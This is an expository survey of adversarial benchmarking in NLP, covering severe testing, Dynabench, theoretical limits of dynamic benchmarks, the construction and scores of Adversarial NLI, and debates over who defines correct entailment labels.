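One confirmed error refutes the claim that a system always follows a rule, while no number of correct answers can prove it. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. In his view, we should credit a theory for surviving serious attempts to refute it, and favourable cases count for little if nobody was looking for unfavourable ones.

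Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, turned this idea into a more exact standard, the severe test. A claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false.

Suppose a system has a flaw that affects one in 10,000 ordinary inputs. A random test of 1,000 items would miss the flaw about nine times in ten, so a clean result is little evidence that the flaw is absent. If skilled people trying to make the system fail would find such a flaw nine times in ten, their failure to find one would be much better evidence.

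An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret because nobody usually knows how likely the searchers were to find a flaw if there was one. That depends on their skill, their time and what they are allowed to see, so a failed search by hurried crowdworkers is weak evidence that a model is sound. One check is to give the same people a system with a known flaw and count how many of them find it. The test is also severe only for the model being searched, because nobody looks for a later model's own weaknesses when it takes the fixed set of items that the search produced.

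Severe testing matters most for safety. Kiela and colleagues argue that the worst case is much more interesting than the average case when people depend on a system in critical settings. A developer might claim, for example, that a system never takes an action its user has forbidden. One confirmed violation would disprove that claim, while thousands of uneventful conversations would test it only weakly, especially if some users will later try to make the system misbehave.

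Many safety claims are about rates, though. If the claim is that a system fails less than once in a million requests, even a hundred failures found by deliberate search don't refute it unless someone also knows how often such requests occur. The argument is weaker still for general ability. Nobody believed that BERT was always right about entailment, so finding another mistake didn't refute anyone's claim.

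### Dynabench

Dynabench put the argument into practice. A visitor to the website wrote an item, saw a current model's answer within moments and could explain why the model had gone wrong. Other people then checked the items that had fooled it. The platform opened with four tasks, and Kiela and colleagues reported these totals in 2021:

| Task | Rounds | Items | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
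| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

The NLI task added a fourth round to Adversarial NLI, in which writers faced two models of different designs so that the data would depend less on the quirks of a single model. In the sentiment task, some writers invented sentences and others edited sentences from real reviews. Editing worked better and produced more varied language. The hate speech team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. For about half of the items in the later rounds, the analysts also made a small change that reversed the correct label.

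The last column of the table was meant to be more than a by-product. Meta AI wrote that the "real metric" for AI should be how often a model makes mistakes when interacting with people. Dynabench measured this as

verified error rate = model errors confirmed by other people / all items written

A lower rate means that the model was harder to fool. The measure can't saturate as a fixed benchmark does, because the writers adapt to each model. But it also depends on the writers, so it can change with their pay, instructions or skill. Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates aren't necessarily comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and models differed. The table gives 33% for NLI, but the same paper puts the verified error rate that crowdworkers achieved in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI below 10%. The two figures probably use different totals.

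To compare two models by this measure, researchers would need similar writers to attack both under the same conditions, and would have to repeat this for every new model. A fixed set of items takes much less work to reuse, which may be why the datasets have been easier to adopt than the measure.

Facebook AI (2021) announced that outside researchers could create their own tasks on Dynabench. Development later moved to MLCommons, an industry consortium known for benchmarks of computer hardware. By then Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 items. It also began to host competitions more generally. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a contest to train language models on small, child-scale amounts of text used Dynabench to receive entries and run its leaderboards, neither of which involves adversarial writing. MLCommons eventually placed Dynabench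 in a working group with another project. The group's page, *Data-centric ML*, lists a plan to add three tasks a year and the aim of finding sustainable funding for the research.

### How far repeated rounds can improve a model

Meta AI expected a "virtuous cycle", in which people find a model's failures, developers use those failures to train a better model, and people then look for failures in the new one. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt asked how much improvement such a cycle can guarantee.

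In each round of their model, developers train a classifier on the current mix of data until its error rate on that mix falls to some small value, ε. Annotators then supply a perfect sample of the classifier's remaining errors, and the organisers add these to the mix. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each problem.

If developers could reach zero error every time, three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would be right wherever an earlier one was wrong, so no two would make the same mistake, and a majority vote of the three would always be correct.

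With imperfect classifiers, the mistakes can overlap, but only a little. Suppose that ε is 5% and the starting data match the problems that matter. The first classifier is wrong on 5% of problems. Those errors make up half of the next mix, so a second classifier with 5% error on the mix can be wrong on at most 10% of them. The two classifiers can therefore both be wrong on at most

ε × 2ε = 2ε²

of all problems, which is 0.5%. The same reasoning limits the third classifier's overlap with the first to 3ε² and with the second to 6ε². The vote goes wrong only where at least two of the three are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². For ε = 5% that is 2.75%, and for ε = 1% it is 0.11%.

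Rounds after the third don't fundamentally improve the guarantee. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently flexible classifiers, there are always cases in which the vote remains wrong on at least ε²/8 of problems, however many rounds follow and however the organisers weight the data and the votes. This happens because each set of errors makes up a smaller share of the data as more sets are added, so a classifier can in effect forget one. With twenty equal sets, it can fail one completely and still have only 5% error overall.

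A more elaborate design lowers the guaranteed error to the order of ε³. The organisers run three rounds, treat the three classifiers' vote as a single classifier, collect its errors and start again, for three groups of three rounds in all. This takes nine rounds of model building and is much harder to organise. Wrong labels add to the difficulty, because no classifier can learn items with random labels. These items keep appearing among the errors and eventually make up a substantial part of the data.

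The proof shows that stalling is possible, but not how common it is. Shirali and colleagues therefore simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures. They first trained a classifier and kept only the items it got right, so that a perfect solution existed. They then gave more weight to the items that each new classifier got wrong, instead of hiring writers. In both datasets, the error of the vote levelled off above zero. On the pictures, runs that started badly stayed behind those that started well, even after extra rounds.

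Most of the theory's assumptions favour adversarial collection, so its negative result is hard to dismiss as an effect of pessimistic assumptions. Real annotators, unlike those in the theory, miss some errors and tend to find the same kinds repeatedly. The assumption that ε stays the same from round to round is unfavourable, however. In practice, models have improved enormously through better designs and much more training on ordinary text, both of which can lower ε. The theorem limits what can be promised from collecting failures when developers' general ability to fit data doesn't improve. It doesn't rule out useful progress after the third round, and it doesn't show whether the collected items make a good test.

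### Are a model's failures good training data?

Collecting examples that defeat a model would be more useful if they also made better training data, as the virtuous cycle requires. Two experiments with models from around 2020 tested this directly.

Kaushik and colleagues ran the larger study, which took seven months and cost about $50,000. They gave the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages to three groups of crowdworkers, and each group wrote five questions per passage. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Everyone earned the same base pay, and the first two groups got a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. In all, 741 people wrote over 150,000 questions.

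The researchers then built training sets of equal size from the same passages. If three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, one set included those three, another included three chosen at random from the five, and another included three questions by people who had worked without a model. The table shows how often BERT gave exactly the right answer after training on each set:

| Test | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on a random choice of adversarial questions | Trained only on questions that fooled BERT |
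|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions written against RoBERTa, a stronger model | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.1% | 30.3% | 23.5% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 56.4% | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 28.6% | 24.7% | 16.1% |

Training on adversarial questions raised scores on adversarial tests. The benefit was larger for RoBERTa. On the questions in the first row, it scored 21.9% after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on twelve other question-answering datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it gave significantly higher scores on nine of the twelve, by more than 10 points on six. The main exception was DROP, on which RoBERTa did far better with adversarial training data. DROP's builders had also collected its questions adversarially.

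The last two columns are evidence against the idea that a model learns little from questions it can already answer. The random sets included many questions that BERT had answered correctly, yet they trained it better than the failures alone. Wrong reference answers may explain some of this, because the researchers had only about a fifth of the questions checked, and a question with a wrong reference answer is especially likely to count as having fooled the model. Even so, a developer who kept only the failures would have thrown away useful training data.

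But a single round may be too short a trial. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty rounds of NLI data collection. To make this affordable, they used only two labels and ten premises, each a paragraph from an old book. Crowdworkers wrote 550 hypotheses per round in each of three settings: with no model, with a fixed model, and with a model retrained after every round. Other workers checked every label, and the researchers kept an item only if all three checkers agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did.

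Researchers wrote the 979 test items about the same paragraphs, without using a model. For the first four rounds, the models trained on ordinary data were the best. Then their accuracy levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After twenty rounds, the model trained on data from the retrained adversary made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

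The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and contained fewer annotation artefacts. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 75.4% on the ordinary data and 69.7% on the data written against the retrained model. In the last round, a typical ordinary hypothesis about the scientist Michael Faraday named his mother. One written against the retrained model said that he had at least nine uncles and/or aunts, which a reader has to work out from the paragraph.

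The adversarial data also helped a newer model, ALBERT, that no writer had tried to fool. It scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary items and 85.8% after training on items written to fool the retrained model. The adversarial items cost about twice as much, but Wallace and colleagues judged them worth the price in the long run because additional ordinary items eventually added little.

Wallace's gains after the third round don't contradict the theory of Shirali and colleagues, which says only that such gains aren't guaranteed. They don't contradict Kaushik's results either. Wallace tested the models on new statements about paragraphs they had trained on, with about 700 training items for each paragraph. When Wallace and colleagues tested the models on HANS and MultiNLI instead, those from all three settings did about as well as the model they started from. The twenty rounds taught the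 models more about the ten paragraphs but didn't measurably improve their performance on NLI in general.

Dynabench's hate speech task provides some evidence of wider benefits. After four rounds, the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and did better than the models HateCheck's creators had tried. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing examples to fool a model, because nobody trained a similar model on the same amount of new data written without that aim.

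These experiments added thousands of items to the training data of models that are tiny by 2026 standards, so the effects may differ in size for current systems. For models of that period, the safest course was to combine the two kinds of data, as Kiela and colleagues recommended. Even in combined data, though, selecting questions that defeated the model could lower accuracy. When Kaushik and colleagues added each set of new questions to 23,100 existing ones, BERT scored 38.8% on BioASQ with the ordinary additions and 31.7% with the ones it had answered incorrectly.

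## How Adversarial NLI was built and what its scores showed

Much of the argument about adversarial benchmarks rests on a single dataset, Adversarial NLI. Nie and colleagues collected it in three rounds, using progressively stronger adversary models. They wanted a large benchmark that the best models of 2019 would fail, and hoped it would last longer than GLUE had.

### One item from start to finish

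Nie and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker received a passage of several sentences and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. The instructions avoided technical terms, describing the required statement as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the passage.

In round 2, one writer received a Wikipedia passage that defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer came up with "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled this an entailment.

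After every attempt, writers saw the probability that the model assigned to each label, so they could tell whether a new wording had brought it closer to a mistake even if its answer hadn't changed. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again with the same passage, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. Once the model chose a different label, the writer stopped and explained why it might have failed. For the melee item, the writer explained that these weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged".

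The model might still have been right and the writer wrong, so other people checked the label. For the melee item, the first verifier chose contradiction, the second chose neutral, and a third settled it by choosing contradiction. If two verifiers had agreed on a different label, they would have overruled the writer, and the item would have gone into the training data only. When nobody agreed, the researchers discarded the item. Writers earned a bonus for each model failure that the verifiers confirmed, so they had little to gain from statements that didn't fit the label.

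The verifier who chose neutral had a point, because the passage explains what melee weapons are for but doesn't strictly rule out their being useful at a distance. A linguist later classed the item as a case of exhaustification, which means assuming that a description has left out nothing relevant.

The development set, which researchers use for tuning and analysis, and the test set contain only failures that verifiers confirmed, in almost equal numbers for each label. By contrast, most items in the training set are ones that the adversary labelled as the writer intended, and nobody else checked those.

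### Three rounds against stronger models

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models with more training data |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
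| Apparent model errors | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |

Nie and colleagues had trained the BERT model on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model of similar design, and added to its training data the items from round 1 and FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. For round 3, they added the items from round 2. In both rounds, they trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

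The verified error rate fell by more than half from round 1 to round 2. The small rise in round 3 came from the new kinds of text, since the rate on Wikipedia passages fell again, to 6.92%. Writers also spent longer on each confirmed failure, an average of 199 seconds in round 1 and 355 seconds in round 2.

Verification removed a large share of the apparent errors:

share not confirmed = 1 − verified error rate / apparent error rate

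This comes to 38% in round 1 and about 51% in rounds 2 and 3. So in about half of the stronger models' apparent failures, other people didn't agree with the writer. A test set built without verifying the failures would have included many of these cases.

### Scores below chance

The table shows accuracy on the three test sets, in per cent. Because the labels are balanced, random guessing would score about 33%.

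| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adversary in round 1 | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa, adversary in round 2 | The same, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, adversary in round 3 | The same, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| BERT | All of the above and round 3 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | All of the above and round 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
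| RoBERTa | All of the above and round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

BERT scored 0.0% on round 1 because the researchers included a hypothesis in that test set only if this BERT model got it wrong. The score would have been zero however good the model was. The same model scored 91.3% on SNLI.

The RoBERTa adversaries scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. They scored above zero because each item had defeated only one randomly chosen copy, and another copy might get it right. But if the failures had come from the quirks of single copies, the other copies would have answered most items correctly. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses shared by this whole class of models.

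Other results support that conclusion. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 25.4% on round 2 and 22.1% on round 3, although no writer had tried to fool it. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested other BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI. They scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on every round, on a version of the F1 measure where 1 is perfect.

Training on adversarial items improved accuracy on such items much more than training on the same amount of older data. When Nie and colleagues replaced about 163,000 SNLI and MultiNLI training items with the same number of adversarial ones, RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 2 development set rose from 26.1% to 42.9%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at about 90%.

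The last three rows of the table compare models with identical training data. RoBERTa scored highest on round 1, SNLI and MultiNLI, but XLNet, a model of a different design, beat it on rounds 2 and 3, in which RoBERTa was the adversary. XLNet's 1.8-point lead on round 2 could easily be chance in a test of 1,000 items, but its 3.9-point lead on round 3 is less likely to be. BERT was slightly behind RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues write that BERT outperformed RoBERTa, but they were comparing it with a RoBERTa model that had not trained on round 3.

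### What kinds of reasoning defeated the models

Writers could attack the models in any way they liked, so the researchers had to work out afterwards what the items tested. A linguist first sorted 500 development items from each round by type of inference. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) annotated all 3,200 development items using a more detailed scheme. One expert spent several hundred hours annotating the items, and assigned a type only if a reader needed that kind of reasoning to reach the label. A second expert repeated the task for 200 items, and the two agreed on 92% of the decisions about main types, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

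An item can belong to several types, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Type | What it covers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting, order | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, idioms, cause and effect | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | Who or what a word refers to, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
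| Tricky | Changes of word order, implied meanings, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning | Outside knowledge and judgements of plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

Some items need very little reasoning from a person. In one news passage, a motorcyclist leaves the road and hits a lamppost. The hypothesis is "The Lamppost was stationary", and the model failed to label it an entailment. In a round 1 item, the passage mentions a Mexican journalist's assassination, and the hypothesis is that another person "laid waste to" him. The writer guessed that the model hadn't learned the phrase.

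The share of numerical items halved between rounds 1 and 3. Williams and colleagues suggest this was partly because the models improved. A model trained on many number problems should be harder to fool with another one, so writers would turn to other kinds of problems. But the passages changed too. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 39.7% of all Wikipedia items were numerical, compared with 17.2% of news items and 3.5% of fiction items.

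The published figures show that nearly all of the fall in the share of numerical items came from the new kinds of text. The development sets contain 2,200 Wikipedia items: 1,000 from round 1, 1,000 from round 2 and 200 from round 3. If 39.7% of them are numerical, that is about 873 items. Round 1 accounts for 408 and round 2 for 385, which leaves about 80 of the 200 in round 3, or 40%. The share among Wikipedia items therefore hardly changed, and writers could still defeat the third adversary with dates and ages.

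The models had nevertheless improved at some number problems. Nie and colleagues tested them on stress tests that other researchers had built by rule, each aimed at one ability or distraction. Training on Adversarial NLI raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and its score on antonyms by about four points. Its scores on negation and word overlap changed by less than a point. Training on the collected failures therefore helped on only some of the stress tests.

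Williams and colleagues also compared how hard each type of item was for the models. The RoBERTa adversary from round 3 assigned an average probability of 0.52 to the correct label on numerical items and 0.41 on reference items. Reference items were the hardest overall, followed by tricky and reasoning items.

Their comparison of genres is less informative. They found Wikipedia the easiest, with an average probability of 0.55 for this model, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the other genres. However, most of the Wikipedia items came from rounds 1 and 2, and this model had been trained on the training sets from those rounds. The items in the other genres all came from round 3 and were included because this model or another copy of it had misclassified them. The gap may therefore reflect how the items were selected more than how hard the texts are.

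### Doubtful items

In the first analysis, the linguist flagged 3 to 4% of the items in each round as ambiguous or debatable. Williams and colleagues looked for more kinds of fault and found faults in about 14% of items. Most of these don't affect the answer. Spelling errors appeared in 5 to 6% of all items, and about 3% contained a lot of text in a foreign language. The expert thought the label was wrong in about 3% of items, and more than one label seemed acceptable in another 3% or so.

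Some labels were correct when the writer chose them but are now wrong. A round 2 passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the label is entailment, because the writer was working in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a system that calculates their ages correctly and answers "contradiction" will be marked wrong.

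The verifiers agreed with the writers about as often as in older datasets. Nie and colleagues reported agreement of between 84 and 86% in each round, compared with 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI. The new items were much harder for models but, by this measure, not noticeably more controversial among people.

### Could a model answer without the passage?

The procedure should remove annotation artefacts as well as find failures, because an item stays out of the test if a giveaway word leads the adversary model to the right label. To check how well this had worked, Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on the hypotheses alone, much as Gururangan and colleagues had done for SNLI with a simpler classifier.

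| What RoBERTa saw | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and hypothesis | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |

On rounds 2 and 3, models that saw the passage scored less than three points higher than models that saw only the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues considered whether the test was very difficult or the training data were poor. To check the training data, they trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone. It scored about 86% on MultiNLI, as well as a BERT model trained on nearly six times as many items, including MultiNLI's own. They concluded that the data were sound and the test was so hard that the best models could do no better than guess from the hypothesis.

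This is good evidence that models learn the task from the training data, but it doesn't explain why guesses from the hypothesis alone were right 46% of the time on round 2, when chance is 33%. Nie and colleagues accept that some bias remained, perhaps because contradictions contain more negations. They describe the result as slightly above chance, which understates a margin of 13 points on round 2 and 16 on round 1.

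In *PECO*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion. They trained models on single sentences from ten NLI datasets and found that in every dataset, one sentence alone helped predict the label. On Adversarial NLI as a whole, a model that saw only the hypothesis beat always guessing the most common label by 14.7 points, compared with 37.8 points on SNLI and about 24 on MultiNLI. By this measure, adversarial collection had made labels harder to predict from one sentence, but not impossible.

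In the original results, a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29 and 33% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, no better than chance. The clues it had learned from those datasets no longer worked, as intended. Only hypothesis-only models trained on Adversarial NLI did better, so they must have picked up new clues from that dataset's writers.

Nie and colleagues reserved some writers' items for the test, so that no model could learn those writers' habits in training. Before training on Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the full test and 31.4% on the reserved writers' items. After training on it, the scores were 53.7% and 49.7%. BERT showed the same pattern, with a gap of about five points. Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible, but since there was no gap before training, the models had probably learned a little about how particular writers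 write.

Clues in the data don't prove that a model relies on them. On round 3, Saxon and colleagues got 48.1% from the hypothesis-only model and 49.8% from a model that also saw the passage. The similar scores suggest that the second model was ignoring the passage, but the two models were often right about different items. According to Saxon and colleagues, both were right on only about 27% of the test. Two unrelated systems with these accuracies would both be right on

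0.481 × 0.498 ≈ 24%

of it, which is nearly as much. The model that saw both texts was evidently doing something different from guessing by the hypothesis, even though it was hardly more successful. Nie and colleagues were therefore right that the test was hard, and Saxon and colleagues were right that artefacts remained in it.

### Scores since 2020

OpenAI's GPT-3 was the first very large language model tested on the dataset. Unlike BERT and RoBERTa, it hadn't been trained on the task and saw at most a few worked examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, the same as guessing. The largest version showed "signs of life" on round 3, where it closed almost half of the gap between chance and the best score at the time, but it remained close to chance on round 2. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train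 Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that scored only about five points higher than GPT-3 on round 2.

Later developers mostly stopped reporting such results. Madaan and colleagues noticed this and tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on five NLI benchmarks, including the round 3 development set. The models did poorly without examples in the prompt. One example helped a lot, and the benefit levelled off at around ten. Even then, no model exceeded 70% on round 3, which made it the hardest of the five.

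The test was still useful for comparing models of different sizes, since larger models within each family did better on it. Madaan and colleagues also trained a model with 70 billion parameters from scratch. Its round 3 score began to rise after about 250 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text, and after about 500 billion it passed the score of a BERT model trained for the task.

Madaan and colleagues also considered whether models had seen the items in training. Nearly every item shared at least one run of eight tokens with the training data, but this overlap doesn't show that a model had seen the questions, because the passages come from public sources such as Wikipedia. They found no convincing sign that the overlap had raised scores.

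They read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model had apparently got wrong and found all of them open to interpretation, so scores on MultiNLI may have little room left to improve. No comparable check is available for this model's much more frequent errors on Adversarial NLI.

Two studies from late 2026 provide the newest scores. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters on the dataset. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six models of 4 to 30 billion parameters with different numbers of examples in the prompt. On round 3, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples, and the best score with examples was 66.8. These scores are F1 averaged over the three labels, which is usually close to accuracy when the labels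 are balanced.

| System | Year | How it learned the task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Training | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Examples in the prompt | – | 34.0 | about 40 |
| Best results listed by Saxon and colleagues | 2021 | Training | 75.5 | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | Examples in the prompt | – | 39.6 | – |
| Best Llama or Mistral model | 2024 | Examples in the prompt | – | – | up to 70 |
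| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 2026 | Training | 70.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 2026 | Examples in the prompt | – | – | 66.8 (F1) |

Differences of a few points between these rows mean little, because the researchers used different training methods and sometimes different parts of the data. When Boufouss and colleagues trained RoBERTa themselves, it scored 58.0% on round 1, almost 16 points below the published result, and about 36% on each of the other rounds.

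Boufouss and colleagues were mainly interested in a version of their model that receives only lists of simple facts instead of the sentences themselves. Some facts come from the sentences, such as that a girl is young, and others from a database of general knowledge, such as that a girl is a child. Reducing the sentences to such facts loses a lot of detail, including the difference between "since 1953" and "in 1953". This version scored 48.0% on round 2 and 44.9% on round 3, and they call it competitive with the RoBERTa of 2019. But the RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses had scored 46.3% and 42.8%, so matching the old results on these rounds is weak evidence that a system can reason from a passage.

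### Did the test last?

Nie and colleagues hoped that their items would stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks had, and that anyone could repeat the procedure once models caught up. Meta AI (2020) was referring to this repetition when it announced that adding new rounds made the task "impossible to saturate".

The fixed set stayed difficult for longer than GLUE did. Models overtook the estimate of human performance on GLUE about a year after its release, but large models still scored no more than 70% on round 3 in 2024, five years after Nie and colleagues collected it. Faulty labels alone do not explain these low scores. If about 3% of the labels are wrong and another 3% are debatable, as Williams and colleagues found, an excellent system should still be able to score around 95%. The weaknesses of one old model do not explain the scores either, because the Llama and Mistral models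 were not used to choose the items.

The idea of a renewable test had less influence, and in practice researchers treated Adversarial NLI as another fixed benchmark. Dynabench added a fourth round, but the studies from 2024 and 2026 still used the third.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes a shift in interest from NLI towards general reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. A benchmark can stay unsaturated partly because few people run their best models on it. The 2026 scores come from small and medium-sized models far from the best available, so they don't show whether round 3 would be difficult for the strongest systems.

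## Who decides what a competent system should get right

Normative evaluation depends on somebody knowing the right answers. For many HANS items this is easy. Logicians and ordinary readers would agree that if the judge called the lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer called the judge. Many everyday inferences are less settled, so their labels depend on whose judgement the test's builder accepts.

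### Four standards and one burrito

Bowman and Dahl give a toy example: does "Ed ate a burrito" entail "Ed ate a sandwich"? They expect most speakers of US English to answer no, but they note that "many pedants and regulatory officials" have argued for yes. A builder could settle the label by at least four standards:

| Standard | What settles the label | Result for the burrito |
|---|---|---|
| A formal rule | Logic and a set of definitions | Entailment only if a definition makes burritos sandwiches |
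| Expert judgement | Specialists in the subject | Depends on the specialist |
| What most people answer | A majority of ordinary readers | Probably not an entailment |
| What a user needs | The purpose of the system | Depends on the purpose |

Logic alone can't settle whether a burrito is a sandwich, so under the first standard people would still have to argue about the definitions. Experts disagree. New York State's tax guidance lists burritos among sandwiches, while a Massachusetts judge ruled in a 2006 dispute over a shopping-centre lease that a burrito is not a sandwich. For users, the answer depends on the task. A program that calculates New York sales tax should count a burrito as a sandwich, but a program that takes lunch orders shouldn't send a burrito to somebody who asked for a sandwich.

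Even if everyone answered no, the label could be either contradiction or neutral. It is contradiction if both sentences describe the same meal, as SNLI's convention about photographs suggests, and neutral if they don't, because Ed may have eaten a sandwich as well. A careful builder could therefore defend any of the three NLI labels.

Linzen's proposal relies mainly on the second standard, since experts write the items to capture "our intuitions". For sentence structure, using experts rather than crowdworkers matters little in principle, but it can change the measured result. On HANS, linguists agreed with the intended labels 97% of the time and crowdworkers only 76%. Majority opinion can also be wrong. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, and a calculator should give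 that answer even if most people disagree.

### Can everyday inference be defined?

Researchers argued about this long before HANS. Ido Dagan and colleagues, who organised the first competitions in recognising entailment, informally defined one text as entailing another if a person who read the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts the dispute that followed.

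Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued in 2005 that the definition needed to be more precise. They wanted it to limit how much world knowledge a reader may use, and to separate what a sentence entails from what it only suggests. Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators. He thought language technology should model the inferences that people make in practice, including those they draw from hints.

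The two views lead to different labels even for ordinary sentences. A reader who learns that most of the passengers in a crash survived will infer that some died, because otherwise the writer would have said "all". But the sentence would still be true if everyone had survived, so it doesn't entail that anyone died.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) argues that no purely logical definition of textual entailment will work. Logic is sometimes too strict. In the paper's example, "There are Algerians in Paris" doesn't strictly entail that there are Algerians in France, because Paris could come to belong to another country. Logic can also be too permissive, since a contradiction strictly entails every statement, however unrelated, and a set of axioms entails theorems that no reader could be expected to work out.

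Dagan's definition handles these cases but also counts inferences that don't follow from what the text asserts. For example, anyone who reads "Lions are dangerous" can infer that they are reading something, and anyone who reads "All your base are belong to us" will infer that the author isn't a native speaker of English. Korman and colleagues therefore count only inferences from the assertion itself. They also replace what a reader *would* infer with what a reader would be *justified* in inferring.

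If most readers make the same mistake, Dagan's definition makes that mistake the correct label. The word "justified" in the revised definition allows somebody to overrule those readers. But counting answers can't show which inferences are justified, so the revised definition again raises the question of who decides.

According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, the field never formally settled the dispute but clearly moved towards Manning's side. SNLI, which Manning co-wrote, gave crowdworkers short instructions and left the rest to their judgement. Karttunen later co-wrote a dataset at the other extreme, in which a theorem-proving program assigned every label.

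### When people keep disagreeing

Manning's approach would be easiest to apply if people made roughly the same inferences on their own. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether they do. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and showed each pair to 50 crowdworkers. Each worker moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of picking a label. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each.

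If there is one right answer and people are sometimes careless, their judgements should form a single cluster around it. If people understand the sentences in two different ways, there should be two clusters. The researchers therefore described the judgements of each pair twice, once with a single bell curve and once with a mixture that could have several:

p(*x*) = *w*₁N₁(*x*) + *w*₂N₂(*x*) + ...

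Here *x* is a position on the slider, each N is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and each weight *w* is the share of judgements that belong to that curve. A mixture can always fit known judgements at least as well as a single curve, so the researchers held back ten judgements per pair and checked which of the two predicted them better.

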